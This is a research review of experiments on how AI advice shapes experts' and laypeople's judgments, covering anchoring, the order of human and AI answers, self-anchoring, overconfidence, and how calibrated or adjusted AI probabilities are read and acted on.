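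Other experiments gave people numbers they had no reason to trust. In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt told people that the advice was useless. Across four experiments, people still moved toward it, even after the researchers accounted for any intention to use it. In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler (2019) presented the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary figures. People gave the arbitrary figures less weight but were still influenced by them.

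These experiments show that a number can pull people's judgments further than its information warrants, but not how strongly an AI's estimate does this to an expert. An AI's estimates usually carry real information, and an expert who works with the same system for months can learn when it fails. The radiologists in Branch and colleagues' study each judged only 12 mammograms, too few to discover that the numbers were worthless. The researchers call their result a proof of principle, expect the effect to be weaker in most conditions, and did not test computer aids.

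Whether a number comes from a person or a computer may matter less than the source's reputation. Hütter and Fiedler got the same results whether they attributed the advice to a person or a computer. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people in an earlier experiment changed their beliefs by similar amounts whether advice was labelled as human or AI. But in *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues found that 124 medical providers and trainees relied more on an earlier assessment when it came from someone with greater expertise. Liaw and colleagues consider this reasonable, but point out that it happens whether or not the assessment is correct. An AI known for its accuracy might have the same effect.

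### Whether the expert or the AI should go first

If an AI's answer anchors experts, committing to their own answer first should reduce the effect. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 radiologists. Eleven saw the AI's output along with the X-ray, and the other eight saw it only after recording their findings.

The AI scored each finding from 0% to 100% and marked those scoring 60% or more with a red triangle. Scores of 59% and 61% carry almost the same information, so if radiologists treat them very differently, the triangle itself has probably influenced them. At the threshold, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately and by 11 points among those who answered first. Those who answered first rarely changed an answer after seeing the output, so much of their jump probably reflects differences between the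 findings on either side of the threshold. The 13-point difference between the groups is a rough estimate of how much more the triangle influenced radiologists who saw it from the start, and it does not rely on planted errors or false claims about accuracy.

The extra influence made little difference to overall accuracy, which was 91% for radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately and 90% for those who gave their own answer first. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, those who saw the output immediately did better when the AI was right (96% versus 94%) and worse when it was wrong (62% versus 66%). The AI's flags had a much smaller effect on findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully.

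In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared showing physicians an AI's analysis first with showing it second. In the winter of 2024–25, 70 American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4, and graders scored their diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps. The average score was 85% for physicians who saw the AI's analysis first, 82% for those who saw it second, and 75% without AI. The trial was too small to detect a three-point difference between the two orders. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second, a difference that chance would not easily produce.

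This doesn't show that physicians should see an AI's opinion first, because the AI's analysis also differed between the groups. Physicians who worked first pasted their answers into the system, and the AI tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. The AI may have had less to add as a second opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines this problem in eight language models and concludes that a clinician's stated reasoning can improve or worsen an AI's advice. A fair comparison would have the AI complete its analysis before it receives the physician's.

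*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports the opposite result in another experiment with physicians. Their diagnoses were most accurate and best calibrated when they received the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis, and least so when they had no AI. Physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice examined the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning, and were better at telling right advice from wrong.

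These physicians benefited from answering first and the veterinary radiologists did not, possibly because the physicians saw the AI's reasoning and could check it. The veterinary radiologists saw only scores and triangles for 33 findings per image. Answering first does not always protect experts from the AI's errors. In the Milan mammography study, radiologists who had recorded a correct reading switched to the AI's wrong rating about a third of the time.

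### Experts who stick to their first answer

Committing to an answer can also make experts resist good advice, an effect researchers call self-anchoring. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, eight radiologists gave their answers before seeing the AI's output. They then changed only 70 of 10,560 judgments, about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI.

The radiologists probably should have changed more of their initial judgments. They reported roughly 750 findings that the AI had not flagged. At least four in five of these must have been wrong by the majority view of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled each image, because the AI missed so few findings by that standard. The standard is imperfect, because the researchers deliberately chose images on which the labelling radiologists disagreed. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished judgment takes effort,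 and they cite research in which people felt more regret after reversing a decision, even when the reversal improved the result.

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) measured self-anchoring in four medical studies. It reports 330 clinicians in total, though the groups it describes add up to 314. In every study, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis.

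The researchers argue that simple agreement is a poor measure of influence, because clinicians may have held the same view before they saw the advice. Their "influence index" is the increase in agreement with the AI between the first and final diagnosis, corrected for chance. They also calculated two ratios:

- The self-anchoring ratio compares how often clinicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice with how often they switched to the right one.
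- The automation bias ratio compares how often they dropped a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it.

A ratio of 1 means that both responses were equally common.

| | Knee MRI | Heart tracings (ECG) | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 12 | 21 | 7 | 274 |
| AI accuracy | 80% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Final agreement with the AI | 71% | 79% | 72% | 81% |
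| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Self-anchoring ratio | 6.94 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| Automation bias ratio | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Final agreement was almost the same in the MRI and X-ray studies, but the AI changed few minds in the MRI study and many in the X-ray study. But the X-ray figures come from only seven doctors and 12 images, and Campagner and colleagues present the studies mainly to demonstrate their measures.

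The researchers interpret the MRI ratio of 6.94 as strong self-anchoring and suggest making radiologists more aware of what the AI can do. But their interpretation has the same weakness Collins found in the opposite claim. The ratio counts only cases in which the AI was right, just as Rastogi and colleagues focused on cases in which it was wrong. Radiologists working alone were right 79% of the time and the AI 80%, so if their errors were unrelated, the AI would have been right in about 52% of disagreements. Always keeping their own answer would then have been almost as good as always switching. The radiologists could have done better only by recognising in which disagreements the AI was likely to be right.

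The ECG study gives stronger evidence of self-anchoring, although its ratio was much lower. Without the AI, those clinicians were right only 56% of the time, so by the same calculation the AI would have been right in about 65% of disagreements. Yet when they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer about half the time.

None of the four studies had a group that saw the AI's advice before giving an answer, so they cannot show that committing to an answer caused the resistance. Clinicians may instead have distrusted the AI. The Danish physicians revised their estimates less after AI advice than after a dipstick result, but both groups had stated a probability beforehand, so self-anchoring alone cannot explain that difference.

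### A design that separates bias from learning

A better experiment would vary how much information a number carries and tell experts the truth about it. Suppose three sources each display either 20% or 80% as the probability of disease. One AI is on the wrong side of 50% in 5% of cases and another in 30%, while the third source picks its number at random. The experts know all this, and researchers can calculate how far each number should move them in log-odds. They can then fit a straight line:

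observed shift = a + b × justified shift

Here *a* is the pull of the number itself, which experts' responses to the random source show directly, and *b* is the weight experts give to real information. For a perfect reasoner, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. Anchoring raises *a* above 0, and automation neglect lowers *b* below 1. An expert can make both errors at once. The table shows how the estimate would change for an expert who starts at 20% and sees "80%", if *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.5.

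| Source of the "80%" | Correct probability | Expert's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random number | 20% | 27% |
| AI wrong in 30% of cases | 37% | 36% |
| AI wrong in 5% of cases | 83% | 62% |

With the middle source, the errors almost cancel and the expert looks nearly perfect. A study using only that source would find no bias, one using only the best AI would find neglect, and one using only random numbers would find anchoring. This could explain some of the disagreement between the anchoring and underweighting views.

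The experiment would also need a group that judges each case twice without advice, to show how much people change their minds without it. Randomly choosing which experts state a probability before seeing the number would show whether they anchor on their own first estimates. Giving experts feedback over many cases would show whether b approaches 1 and a shrinks as they learn how reliable each source is.

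Researchers have started to study parts of this problem. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* records people's beliefs before and after they see an AI's recommendation. Participants' initial leanings correlated at only 0.23 with the recommendations, so shared evidence is probably less of a complication than when a radiologist and an AI read the same X-ray. In *Anchor-In-The-Loop*, Suffel (2026) plans to vary when people see a fallible AI's advice and whether they are warned about its accuracy.

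## Whether AI advice makes people more certain than their accuracy warrants

Suppose a forecaster expects inflation of 3% next year and is 90% sure that it will be between 1.4% and 4.6%. An AI then forecasts 3.1%. The forecaster's best guess hardly moves, but the forecaster feels reassured and narrows the 90% range to between 2% and 4%. If the AI's forecast contained little new information, the true figure will fall outside this range more than one time in ten. Most experiments on anchoring would not detect this error, because they measure only how far people's best guesses move.

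### Advice that agrees with the expert

Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, distinguish a person's best guess from their distribution, the probabilities they assign to all possible answers. Researchers often elicit a distribution by dividing the full range of answers into intervals and asking how likely each one is to contain the truth (Hu and Simmons, 2023). An inflation forecaster might give one probability for 1% to 2%, another for 2% to 3%, and so on. The more probability they put into a few neighbouring intervals, the more certain they are.

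In several experiments, Soll and colleagues varied the quality of a human, not AI, adviser and measured how closely the advice matched each person's initial opinion. When a good adviser largely agreed with them, people barely changed their best guesses, so their accuracy barely changed, but they became considerably more confident.

Earlier researchers concluded that people give advice too little weight, but they tracked only best guesses. Soll and colleagues argue that people take more advice than this research suggests. Their own measure, the "influence of advice", reflects changes in both the best guess and the confidence around it. The weights that researchers calculate in studies of AI advice also leave out changes in confidence. If a pathologist estimates 30% tumour cells, sees that an AI also estimates 30%, and keeps the same estimate, researchers cannot calculate a weight, although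 the pathologist may now be much surer. Researchers could detect this change by asking the pathologist for a range before and after the advice, and they could check how often the ranges contained the true figure.

It is often reasonable to become more certain when a good adviser agrees, because the agreement is evidence. But people's intervals are usually too narrow already, as Moore and Healy reported, and *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, describes overconfidence in such judgments as pervasive. Advice that raises confidence without improving accuracy therefore increases this overconfidence.

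In other circumstances, the experiments on advisers found that advice improved accuracy or reduced overconfidence. Both are possible because overconfidence is a gap between certainty and accuracy, and advice can change either.

### How shared errors make an interval too narrow

Suppose the forecaster and the AI are equally accurate, and each makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Working alone, the forecaster should give a 90% interval that extends 1.64 points on either side of the best guess. With the AI's forecast in hand, the forecaster does something sensible and averages the two. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the average has a standard deviation of:

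√((1 + ρ) / 2)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation falls to 0.71 points, so the interval should extend 1.16 points on either side. But the forecaster and the AI have probably learned from much of the same data and may make many of the same errors. If ρ is 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.89 points, and the interval should extend 1.47 points on either side.

A forecaster who overlooks the shared errors will state an interval of 1.16 points on either side. That is only 1.3 standard deviations of the average's true error, so the interval contains the true figure about 81% of the time. The typical error of the forecaster's best guess is 11% smaller than before, but the truth falls outside the stated interval almost twice as often as it should.

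This is also signal dependence neglect, but for a quantity instead of a yes/no event. The table shows how often a stated 90% interval contains the true value when ρ is 0.6, both for this forecaster and for one who was overconfident from the start.

| | Well-calibrated forecaster | Overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's forecast | 90% | 50% |
| Averages, keeps the interval as wide as before | 93% | 55% |
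| Averages, narrows it by 11% (the correct amount) | 90% | 50% |
| Averages, narrows it by 29% (as if errors were independent) | 81% | 41% |

The same AI forecast can improve or worsen an overconfident forecaster's calibration, even if it improves their best guess equally in both cases. Calibration improves if the forecaster changes only their best guess, but worsens if they also become more certain because they treat the AI as an independent second opinion.

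### What disagreement should do to certainty

In the example above, it would be a mistake to be more certain when the AI's forecast is close to one's own than when it is far away, though doing so seems natural. The error of the average depends on the sum of the two errors, while the gap between the forecasts depends on their difference. When the errors are normal and equally large, the sum and the difference are unrelated, so the correct interval is 1.47 points on either side whether the forecasts are 0.1 or 2 points apart.

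But the example assumes that the forecaster knows how large the errors tend to be. Some questions are much harder than others, and the gap between two forecasts helps show how hard a question is. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for each forecast, and half are hard, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A forecaster who can't tell easy questions from hard ones should give an interval of about 2.6 points on either side. If the AI's forecast is only 0.2 points away, the probability that the question is easy rises from 50% to 78%, and the interval should shrink to 1.3 points. If the AI's forecast is 2 points away, the question is almost certainly hard, and the interval should widen to 2.9 points even though the forecaster now has more information.

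On a yes/no question, disagreement with an AI should reduce an expert's certainty. Suppose a doctor is 70% sure of a diagnosis and an AI is right 75% of the time. Assume their errors are unrelated and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the AI agrees, the doctor should be 88% sure. If it disagrees, the doctor should switch to the AI's answer but be only 56% sure of it.

People may instead ignore advice or accept it outright. *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* (2021) reports that participants tended to do one or the other, departing from the Bayesian answer, though individuals differed a great deal. A doctor who ignored the AI would stay about 70% sure of the original diagnosis, and one who accepted its advice outright would become about 75% sure of the AI's diagnosis, when 56% confidence in the AI's diagnosis was justified.

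Rosbach and colleagues found that when pathologists were wrong, they were less confident if the AI disagreed with them than if it had made a similar mistake. This fits the idea that disagreement keeps people cautious, but the comparison cannot show whether disagreement lowered the pathologists' confidence or agreement raised it.

### An explanation that added confidence but not accuracy

AI often gives reasons for its answers, and these can affect people's confidence separately from the answers themselves. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the two effects in sequence in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Their participants, 27 master's students in scientific and technical fields, solved up to 16 visual puzzles and earned money for each correct answer. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing.

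For each puzzle, participants chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer and could revise both. Finally, they saw either a written explanation from a language model or a heatmap of the puzzle, and could revise again. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
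| Before the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made participants more accurate and left their confidence almost unchanged, so the answer alone reduced any overconfidence they started with. Adding the explanation raised their confidence without further improving their accuracy.

Average confidence was stable after participants saw the AI's answer, but it may have fallen when the AI disagreed with them and risen when it agreed. The data contain many disagreements because each of the two blocks ended early if a participant's first answer had differed from the AI's four times. In these cases, participants who were surer of their first answer gave it up less often. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time if their initial confidence was 1, and 36% of the time if it was 5. That would protect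 them from the AI's errors only if their confidence was a good guide to their accuracy.

Confidence rose by only 0.2 points after the explanation, though chance would rarely produce a change that consistent. Participants may have become surer simply from looking at the puzzle for longer. The study can't rule this out, because the explanation always came last and no group answered a third time without one. The explanations did not help participants find the AI's mistakes. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants were right 34% of the time both before and after reading the explanation.

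Explanations helped more in another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 students answered ten logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test (LSAT) with advice from an AI that got four of them wrong. Students who saw only the AI's answers were right 48.5% of the time. Those who also read its explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone. The explanations helped students both to accept the AI's right answers and to reject its wrong ones, though they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

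The researchers suggest that written reasons are easier to check against a written argument than against a pattern of shapes. The two experiments also used different models, whose explanations may have differed in quality. In the LSAT experiment, participants rated how much they trusted the AI's support but not how sure they were of each answer, so the experiment does not show whether the better-performing students were also better calibrated.

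### Higher scores and equally inflated self-estimates

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, used the same exam to study whether people know how well they have done with an AI's help. They recruited 246 people in the United States online and gave them 20 LSAT questions. Participants had to send ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least one message about each question. Afterwards, they estimated how many questions they had answered correctly.

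People who took the test with AI answered 13.0 questions correctly on average but estimated 16.5. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who took the same test without AI averaged 9.5, so AI seemed to improve performance while leaving people overconfident about it. When the researchers fitted a statistical model to both samples, the tendency to overestimate appeared about twice as strong among those who used AI.

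That comparison combined two studies from different times, so Fernandes and colleagues ran a second study that included a group working without AI. They told all participants that accurate self-estimates would earn a bonus.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 207 | 245 |
| Correct answers out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Own estimate of correct answers | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |
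| Average confidence when right (0 to 100) | 78 | 86 |
| Average confidence when wrong (0 to 100) | 73 | 83 |

People with AI overestimated their score by about four questions in twenty, as in the first study, but so did people without it. The same statistical model no longer detected a difference in bias between the two groups. AI appears to have raised scores and self-estimates by about the same amount, leaving people about as overconfident as those without it.

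But the source of the overconfidence may have changed. In the first study, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would answer 17.7 questions correctly, but it averaged about 13.7. More than half described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Someone who copies an AI's answers and overrates the AI by four questions will overrate their own score by about the same amount. If this is the main cause, telling people how accurate the AI is on such questions should help more than encouraging them to doubt themselves. General knowledge of AI did not help, as people who reported more technical understanding of it overestimated their scores slightly more in both studies.

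People can also estimate their total score correctly while being miscalibrated on individual questions. Suppose someone gives ten answers with 90% confidence and ten with 50% confidence, and so expects to get 14 right. If seven answers in each set are right, the estimate of the total is correct, but the person was overconfident in the first ten answers and underconfident in the other ten.

The confidence ratings for each question are more favourable to AI than the paper's title suggests. Averaged over right and wrong answers, confidence was roughly 85 with AI and 75 without, while accuracy was 67% and 49%. If the ratings were probabilities, confidence would have exceeded accuracy by about 18 points with AI and 27 without. But the slider ran from "unsure" to "certain", and a person who marks 50 may not mean a 50% chance. The ratings also show that people had little idea which of their answers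 were right. For a typical participant, a right answer had a higher rating than a wrong one about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without, where guessing would give 50%.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) gives clearer evidence that AI advice itself raises confidence, because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive it or work alone. Those who received advice gained more confidence in themselves during the task than those who worked alone. The more they relied on the advice, the more confidence they gained, regardless of how confident they were at the start. Some of this increase may have been justified if the advice improved their answers. It would be more worrying if people kept the extra confidence on later tasks they had to do alone.

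### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

People can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do so when an AI offers an answer. They ran five online experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them.

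The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In most of the experiments, participants decided for each question whether to ask for the AI's answer. In the last one, the answer appeared automatically. The table leaves out results from groups in some experiments who won or lost money on their answers.

| How participants received the AI's answer | People in the experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
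|---|---|---|---|
| Live, on request | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| Saved answer, on request | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| Saved answer, on request, with confidence ratings | 812 | 17% | 1% |
| Saved answer, on request, no ratings | 843 | 32% | 2% |
| Saved answer, shown automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% |

Only the third experiment provides evidence of an effect on confidence. Average confidence rose from 30 out of 100 without AI to 76 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The confidence rating isn't strictly a probability either, but on average it roughly matched accuracy without AI and far exceeded it with AI. Since accuracy fell by almost two thirds, the AI must have led some participants to give wrong answers to questions they would have got right alone.

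Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that when an AI offers a fluent answer, people set a lower threshold for how much they need to know before responding. The confidence ratings in their study point to a simpler explanation, which is that the threshold stays the same but the AI makes people much more confident, so they say "I don't know" less often. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare people with equal confidence and see whether those who had used the AI were still more willing to answer.

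The researchers argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the effect, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that, so Collins's objection to similar experiments applies here. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading models, all of them failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. A person used to such models would have some reason to expect a right answer. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends on the choice of questions. Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

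Financial incentives made participants somewhat more careful. Some gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining, so it paid to answer only when they were more than 50% sure. In the third experiment, participants with access to the AI asked for its answer less often when they had these incentives, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. But they still declined only 2% of the questions and lost about 6 cents per question on average, while people without AI declined 21% and lost about 1 cent.

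## Whether a well-calibrated AI probability is the best one to show

Developers can change the probability that an AI displays without changing the AI. The usual advice is to calibrate this number and assume that people will then give it the right weight. Some researchers object that a calibrated number can mislead an expert who knows things the AI doesn't, and others that people misread calibrated numbers. The experiments on these questions tested members of the public, not doctors or forecasters, and most recorded people's decisions instead of their probability judgments.

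### Why a number that is right on average can mislead an expert

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that an expert who uses a perfectly calibrated AI sensibly may still be unable to make the best decisions. Their argument starts from a rule that seems hard to dispute: a doctor who would treat one patient should also treat any other patient for whom the doctor's own confidence and the AI's probability are both at least as high. Such a rule is called monotone.

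An AI's calibration is an average over all the patients who receive the same number. A doctor who has examined those patients can divide them into groups, and the AI's number may be too high for one group and too low for another. The table shows how this can prevent every monotone rule from giving the best decisions. It follows the pattern of an example in the proof, with invented percentages. Each filled cell represents 100 patients, and the doctor should treat anyone whose probability of disease exceeds 50%.

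| Doctor's own confidence in disease | Ill when AI displays 40% | Ill when AI displays 50% | Ill when AI displays 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. For example, it displays 40% for 300 patients, and 120 of them are ill. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since the share of patients who are ill rises from 20% to 50% to 60% as the doctor becomes more confident.

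The best policy is to treat only the three groups in which 80% are ill. This policy is right for 80% of all patients, but when the AI displays 50%, it requires the doctor to treat the medium-confidence patients and not the high-confidence ones. No monotone rule allows this, and the best monotone rule is right for only 70% of patients.

Such a pattern could arise if the high-confidence patients at 50% have old scars that alarm the doctor and somewhat raise the AI's estimate, while those at 40% have symptoms missing from the AI's data. The theorem shows that such cases can exist, but not how common they are or how much harm they do.

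### The alignment condition

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence aligned with the expert's if, whenever both are at least as confident about one group of patients as about another, the disease is at least as common in the first group. The percentages in the table would then never fall from left to right or from top to bottom, but they fall from 80% to 20% along the bottom row and again down the middle column. If the AI is perfectly aligned, at least one monotone rule is optimal, though the expert still has to find it.

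Developers can achieve alignment by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the expert's confidence, a technique called multicalibration. For the high-confidence patients in the table, the AI would display 80% where it now displays 40%, and 20% where it now displays 50%. Developers need records of the expert's past confidence and the outcomes to do this, and the expert has to state their confidence before seeing the AI's number.

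A multicalibrated probability already takes the expert's confidence into account, so it is the correct combined probability, and the expert should usually adopt it unchanged. An expert who adjusts it toward their own opinion counts that opinion twice, much as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues counted shared evidence twice. The exception is an expert who knows something that a coarse confidence label such as "high" doesn't capture.

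Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in practice by reanalysing responses from 471 Americans who had answered two-option questions with an AI's help. The questions were about which city a photo showed, which period a painting came from, whether a comment was sarcastic, and whether a person earned over $50,000. The table gives the chance that a case where the correct answer was "yes" received a higher probability than one where it was "no".

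| Task, from best to worst aligned | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 84.4% | 79.0% | 84.7% |
| Art | 86.7% | 72.7% | 82.0% |
| Sarcasm | 89.9% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Income | 80.0% | 77.3% | 79.9% |

People using the AI did better than the AI alone only on the best-aligned task, which fits the theory. But they did almost as well as the AI on the worst-aligned task, so there is no clear trend. The tasks also differed in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

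### A card game that varied alignment

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 Prolific participants. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black, and gave the probability that it was red. They then saw an AI's calibrated probability and could change both answers.

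The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the poorly aligned group, if the pile had more red cards than the AI's number suggested, participants tended to see too few red cards. The two better-aligned groups saw either a fair sample or one biased in the opposite direction. When their first guess was wrong, participants in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the colour more common in the pile.

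This result doesn't show that alignment caused the improvement, because the groups also saw different cards. The researchers calculated that the groups would have performed almost equally well if participants had used the best monotone rule, so the limit described by the theorem cannot explain much of the gap.

A fourth group provides a cleaner test. It saw the same kind of cards as the poorly aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's probability separately for each of four levels of participant confidence, using data from 302 of the 703 people. This group chose the more common colour about 2 points more often than the poorly aligned group. The evidence for this improvement was strong when participants' first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. Recalibration removed only part of the misalignment, reducing the largest violation from 20 points to 12, so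 a more thorough correction might help more.

Alignment could also make the best rule easier to learn. In the card game, the AI displayed 13 different numbers and the researchers sorted participants' confidence into four levels, giving 52 combinations. With alignment, a person needs to learn only four cut-offs for the AI's number, one for each level of their own confidence, instead of the best decision for every combination.

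*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) quantifies this advantage by measuring how much a learner loses over T cases compared with someone who knows the best rule from the start. With H levels of human confidence and B different AI probabilities, the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T). Under perfect alignment, a learner can keep the loss to about √(H × T × log T), which does not depend on B.

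The researchers tested this by running learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. The algorithms that assumed alignment learned faster on every task except the income task, but the test did not include human learners. The mathematics also assumes that the learner always finds out what the right decision was, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the customer would have repaid it.

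### When the AI overstates or understates its confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond to AI confidence that is too high or too low. In each of two experiments, 126 Prolific participants judged whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People working alone were right about 65% of the time.

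In the second experiment, the researchers told participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also learned the right answers to ten practice questions and the AI's overall accuracy on them. The table shows how often participants adopted the AI's advice in the 30 main questions, and how many percentage points of accuracy they gained from it.

| AI's average confidence | Adoption, not told | Accuracy gain, not told | Adoption, told | Accuracy gain, told |
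|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 | 45% | 7.0 |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 | 59% | 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 | 46% | 8.0 |

Only about a quarter of the participants with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem without being told. Participants followed the overconfident AI too readily and the underconfident one too rarely, and in both cases their accuracy improved less than that of people with the well-calibrated AI.

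Telling participants that the AI was miscalibrated helped about three quarters of them recognise it, but did not detectably improve their accuracy. Those with the overconfident AI became so wary that they adopted its advice less often than people with the well-calibrated AI, although both systems were equally accurate. Participants who learned that the AI was underconfident should have followed its advice more often, but did not detectably do so. In both groups, people who knew about the miscalibration also trusted the accuracy of the AI's answers less.

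The wording of the warning may have contributed to this overreaction. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%, a gap twice as large as the real one. Giving the actual figures in the warning, or correcting the displayed number, might have worked better.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, also found that people follow confident advice whether or not it is right. They gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, then saw a suggestion labelled as high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the suggestions, and half were right.

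The researchers call the AI calibrated on puzzles where it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on these puzzles, but by only 2 points on puzzles where the AI was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Participants were especially reluctant to accept low-confidence advice. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one with low confidence, they ended up wrong about six times as often as right. When its confidence was high, they ended up wrong only about half as often as right.

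These results are weaker evidence about calibration than the researchers suggest, because calibration is a property of many judgments together. A perfectly calibrated AI is still wrong in one out of five cases where it displays 80%, and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Their experiment shows the value of an AI that is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which is closer to resolution than to calibration. The two kinds of advice also came with different puzzles, so the puzzles may account for some of the difference in results.

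### Correcting for how people read probabilities

Even a calibrated number may not have the intended effect if people don't take it at face value. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people make risky choices, holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula for the weight people give to a stated probability p is:

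w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, people act on probabilities as stated, and a lower γ means more distortion. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) used a γ of 0.71, which earlier researchers had estimated for Americans. At that value, people act on a stated 90% as if it were about 79%, and on 10% as if it were about 17%.

Their correction applies the formula in reverse. It first calibrates the AI's probability, then displays the number that people should interpret as that probability. This deliberately makes the displayed number too extreme. With the researchers' approximation of the reversed formula, a calibrated 80% appears as about 94%, and a calibrated 20% as about 13%.

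The researchers tested it in two experiments with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, before and after seeing the AI's probability that the borrower would repay it. Each person judged 20 cases and saw the real outcome after each one.

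Calibration alone barely changed the correlation between people's ratings and the AI's predictions. Adding the correction raised the correlation in both experiments. People did not report trusting the corrected AI more, so the correction seems to have affected their behavior without changing their opinion of the system.

Calibration may have had little effect because the AI was already fairly well calibrated. Before calibration, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was only about 9 percentage points for rain and 6 for loans. Calibrating a badly miscalibrated AI would be a stronger test.

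Nizri and colleagues measured how closely people's ratings followed the AI, not whether people cancelled on the right days or approved the right loans, so the higher correlation doesn't show that people made better decisions. Some of the increase may have arisen because numbers near 0% and 100% prompt clearer answers on a five-point scale.

The correction could also make experts' own probability estimates less well calibrated. A forecaster who adopts "94%" as their own estimate would be overconfident, since such events would happen only 80% of the time. The formula describes how people weigh probabilities when choosing what to do, and a doctor or analyst may read a number differently when estimating a probability.

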